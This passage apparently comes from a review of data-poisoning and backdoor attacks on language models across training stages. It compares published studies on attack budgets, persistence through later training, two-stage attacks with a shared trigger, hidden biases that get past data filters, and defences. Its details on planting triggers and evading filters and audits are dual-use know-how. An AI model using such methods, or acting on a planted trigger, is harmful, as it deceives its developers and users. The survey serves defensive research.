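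In preference training, the model learns from people's judgements about which answers are better. Some methods first train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on them directly. The judges may be paid annotators or ordinary users who vote answers up or down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user could use a few hundred prompts and votes to plant false facts and insecure coding habits in a model. Some developers also use reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves no human preferences to poison.

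A customer may then fine-tune the finished model on a small data set for a particular task. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) studied customers who want a document-summarising model and get their data, or a model already trained on it, from an attacker. The poisoned examples made summaries toxic, biased or factually wrong without needing a trigger. The customer can also be the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe people who use a company's fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals.

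Finally, a developer may train a model on another model's answers. Whoever controls the source model or publishes its answers has access to this stage. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used such answers to give models a hidden bias in favour of a chosen subject.

| Stage and study | Access | Budget | Knowledge | Coordination | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-training** (Hu and colleagues) | Adds web documents | Up to 0.1% of the text | Nothing about the model or its training | None | Static |
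| **Instruction tuning** (Sanderson and colleagues) | Replaces requests and answers | 0.5% to 2% of the refusals | Does not use the model's parameters | Can share a trigger with an attacker at the next stage | Static |
| **Preference training** (Hillel and colleagues) | Writes prompts and votes on the answers | Hundreds of votes | Sees the model's answers | None | Static in the tests, but could change after each update |
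| **Customer fine-tuning** (Thota and Nilizadeh) | Publishes a data set, or a model trained on it | 2.5% to 50% of the examples | What honest examples look like and, in some tests, the defence | None | Static |
| **Learning from another model** (Draganov and colleagues) | Supplies the other model's answers | All the examples in the main tests | Need not know which model will train on them | None | Static |

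The five older dimensions fit all of these attacks, but some of their usual values do not. Pre-training text has no labels, so "clean-label" does not apply to it. In instruction tuning the answer serves as the label, and in preference training the vote does. In the attack Hillel and colleagues describe, the user chooses the prompt and the vote. The model writes the answer, though the user can influence it through the prompt. Older schemes treat query access as a way to learn about a model, but here an attacker who can also vote can use it to change the model.

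Timing also depends on how the developer collects the data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes training on preferences gathered beforehand from training on live feedback. Only live feedback allows the dynamic attacks that Bose and colleagues study.

### What later training does to an attack

An attacker who poisons an early stage of training usually has no control over the later ones. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that this makes lasting effects much harder to achieve, and that poison added during instruction tuning may be harmless by the time a model is released. Experimental results differ on how often that happens.

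The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived all later training. It rarely worked straight after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the format of users' requests, but it began to work once instruction tuning taught the model that format. When the trigger was a file path, the largest model produced the malicious command on 92.0% of prompts after instruction tuning, and about as often after preference training and reinforcement learning. The final figures for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. A developer who tested for the backdoor only before instruction tuning would probably have missed it.

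Sanderson and colleagues found the opposite. Clean preference training cut their backdoor's success to near zero in all four models they tested. Souly and colleagues also reduced a backdoor's success to near zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using simulated safety training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned reasoning examples, preference training on 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning weakened the attack, but it still succeeded more than half the time. The model also did worse on ordinary benchmarks.

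The subject of the later training may explain much of the difference. Hu et al. and Sanderson et al. both took their preference data from HH-RLHF, a collection in which people judge whether answers are safe. Sanderson et al.'s backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which those judgements discourage. Hu et al.'s backdoor made an agent run a command when it encountered a file path, which has little to do with safety judgements about conversations. The two studies also poisoned different stages and used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

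Earlier work fits this explanation. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four kinds of attack, each poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training text, and three still had a measurable effect after later training. The simplest, which disrupted the model's answers, persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned.

Text that nobody planted can have lasting effects too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pre-trained on favourable writing about AI behaved better than other models, even after all of them had the same later training, which included millions of conversations.

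Later training can even activate an attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor by Gloaguen and co-workers that stays dormant until a customer fine-tunes the model, so a customer who inspected the model beforehand might find nothing wrong. Its designers did not need to know the customer's data or settings, though they tested it only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

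A model can learn the poisoned data without reliably acting on it. In tests reported in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a tenth of the preference pairs favoured answers hostile to AI. The models learned to rate the attacker's answer higher in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but they produced such answers less reliably on new prompts. A tester who checks only what a model prefers may overestimate the attack's effect.

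### Attackers at more than one stage

Sanderson and colleagues also let an attacker poison two stages with the same trigger. On their smallest model, with DPO as the second stage, they found:

| Refusals poisoned in instruction tuning | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The effect was greater when preference training used a reward model. On its own, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs achieved almost nothing, but it largely succeeded in the bigger models when the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusals. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because a developer who tests each stage separately would conclude that both are safe.

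They describe the second and fourth rows as equal budgets of 1.5%. But the percentages refer to different data sets, so adding them does not give a number of examples. 0.5% of the refusals, for example, is about 22 examples. The comparison shows that poisoning both stages helps, but not how an attacker with a fixed number of examples should divide them between the stages.

Sanderson and colleagues also conclude that clean preference training only deactivates a backdoor. Their two-stage tests don't establish this, because the attacker poisoned the preference data that would otherwise have removed the backdoor, so it may never have gone away. In a more informative three-stage test, clean DPO came between the poisoned instruction tuning and a final stage with a poisoned reward model. The final stage could not restore the backdoor, so the benefit of clean training lasted, at least in that test.

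Attackers at different stages can coordinate with little effort, since they only have to agree on a trigger. They do seem to need a shared trigger. When two attackers used different triggers and a prompt contained both, the model behaved much as it did with the later attacker's trigger alone.

An attacker who can poison both training stages is more capable than one who can poison only one, provided the first attacker's budget at each stage is at least as large. An attacker who can only publish web pages cannot be ranked against one who can only vote on answers.

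### Poison that filters do not catch

Draganov and colleagues tested whether a defender could remove poison from another model's answers before training on them. Their data set contained 52,000 requests with short, ordinary-looking answers, meant to make a model express fondness for Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. To measure the effect, they asked the trained model to name its favourite in the relevant category, wording the question 50 ways, and counted how often it named the chosen subject. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

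The attack worked with answers from either source model, Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1, and in nearly all pairings of these with the four trained models. In earlier work, related effects had mostly disappeared when the source model and the trained model came from different families.

The attack also still worked against 11 defences applied to the data. Some of these were unrealistically strong. In one, a language model received a full description of the attack, including the chosen subject, and removed every example it found suspicious. In another, a language model paraphrased every answer. The table shows the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 Mini named the chosen subject after training on answers from Gemma 3.

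| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of a tenth of the data | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Filter that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The word-frequency filters and language-model filters removed at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they wrongly removed from clean data. A language model given suitable instructions caught every poisoned example in five other attacks, so the filters were not weak in general.

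"Survived" needs some qualification. The count of 11 includes random removal, which is a control and not a serious defence. Paraphrasing more than halved the effect for three of the four subjects in the table, so Draganov and colleagues understate the reductions when they call them marginal. The classifier eliminated the effect for Stalin. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training text as a defence against poisoning, and these results suggest that rewriting can help but a defender should not rely on it alone.

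The attacker also needs a large share of the data. In the paper's experiments, every example was poisoned unless otherwise stated, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. The attack therefore suits someone who supplies a whole data set better than someone who slips a few examples into it. For simple backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than the percentage.

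The strength of the effect was hard to predict. After training on pro-Reagan answers, Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma 4 12B 6%. The experiments covered short answers and planted preferences, not harmful skills such as writing insecure code. They did not include reinforcement learning, and Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

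They recommend adding to data filters both audits of the trained model and white-box methods, which examine the model's internal workings, for example by comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The case for this so far is mainly that the filters failed, and there is limited evidence that the additions would work. Direct questions raised suspicion in every test of a model with the ordinary version of the attack, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. They worked much worse on a version in which mentions of Reagan triggered a fondness for Catholicism. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

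### What the defender can examine

Cinà and colleagues described the defender's needs as well as the attacker's capabilities. The defender's needs matter more for language models, because some companies download a data set and others download only a finished model.

Thota and Nilizadeh assign a different defence to each. A defender with the data calculates how strongly each example influenced the trained model, then checks the most influential ones for signs such as toxic language or factual errors. The defender then trains the model further to reverse the effect of the suspicious examples. Across six data sets and nine models, this restored 85.3% of the original behaviour on average and used a quarter to a sixth of the computing resources that retraining would.

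A defender who has the model but not its training data makes small changes to documents that preserve their meaning, then measures how much the model's summaries change. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to these changes as clean ones. In the standard tests, this method identified every poisoned model and raised no false alarms. But it doesn't repair the model, and a defender without the training data cannot identify the examples whose effect needs reversing.

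Both defences remained fairly effective against defence-aware attackers. Recovery fell to 78–82%, and detection of poisoned models to 95–98%. But the first defence relies on a minority of examples having unusual influence. In their main tests, Draganov and colleagues poisoned every example, so perhaps none would stand out. They tried 11 defences, but not influence analysis.

Thota and Nilizadeh call the second situation "black-box", although the defender has the model's parameters, can run it locally and could also use white-box methods. Li and colleagues avoid this confusion by listing four levels of access for defenders: all of the parameters, only those of an adapter (a small add-on to the model), the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or only the text it produces. Some defenders also have other resources, such as a clean copy of the model or a set of harmful requests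 with safe answers. If those requests cover a different kind of harm from the one the attacker planted, the defence may fail or make matters worse.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) assumes that an attacker who publishes a finished model cannot control what happens after release. This gives the defender one advantage, which is being able to alter the model or monitor it in use. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This check requires no access to the data or the parameters, and it works the same way whichever stage the attacker poisoned.

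### Replacing or extending the old dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities for attacks on generative models: control of training data, control of the model, query access, and control of resources such as web pages that the model reads while in use. They class poisoned data and poisoned models as supply-chain attacks. They also sort attacks by learning stage, but their main division is between training and deployment. A web author, a crowd worker and a user who votes on answers therefore all have "training data control", even though their data enters training at different stages. The list also omits the label limit, which is in their scheme for predictive models. A similar entry would describe the user in Hillel and colleagues' attack, who cannot write the answers.

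*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, which covers 65 papers, considers the older terms not fully suited to generative models. It adds persistence as a measure, with separate categories for whether an attack survives defences, further training, or a change of task. It also uses "model poisoning" to mean that an attacker controls the training procedure and hands over the finished model, whereas in federated learning the term means sending false updates.

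*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that the word "poisoning" is not enough by itself, because the target may be pre-training text, preference data, an agent's memory or a benchmark. Li and colleagues classify attacks and defences by whether they occur before, during or after fine-tuning. In their tests, defences designed for one period rarely worked against attacks from another.

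*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) includes an attack's phase and persistence among six dimensions. But it lists poisoning and backdoors as inherently persistent, which Sanderson and colleagues' results contradict. Whether an attack survives depends on the later training as well as the attack, so persistence is a test result rather than an attacker capability. The attacker profile should instead include how much the attacker knows about the later training and whether the attacker can influence it.

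The old dimensions therefore need extending, not replacing. An attacker profile for a language model should also state:

- **The stages the attacker can reach**, with a separate budget for each.
- **The later training**, including what the attacker knows about it. A test should measure the attack after every stage, because a backdoor may disappear at one stage or first appear there.
- **The source of the examples.** The attacker may write them, influence the victim's own model through prompts, or control another model whose answers the victim copies.

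The defender needs to be described in the same way, including what access it has to the data, the parameters and the outputs, and whether it has any clean data or an earlier copy of the model.
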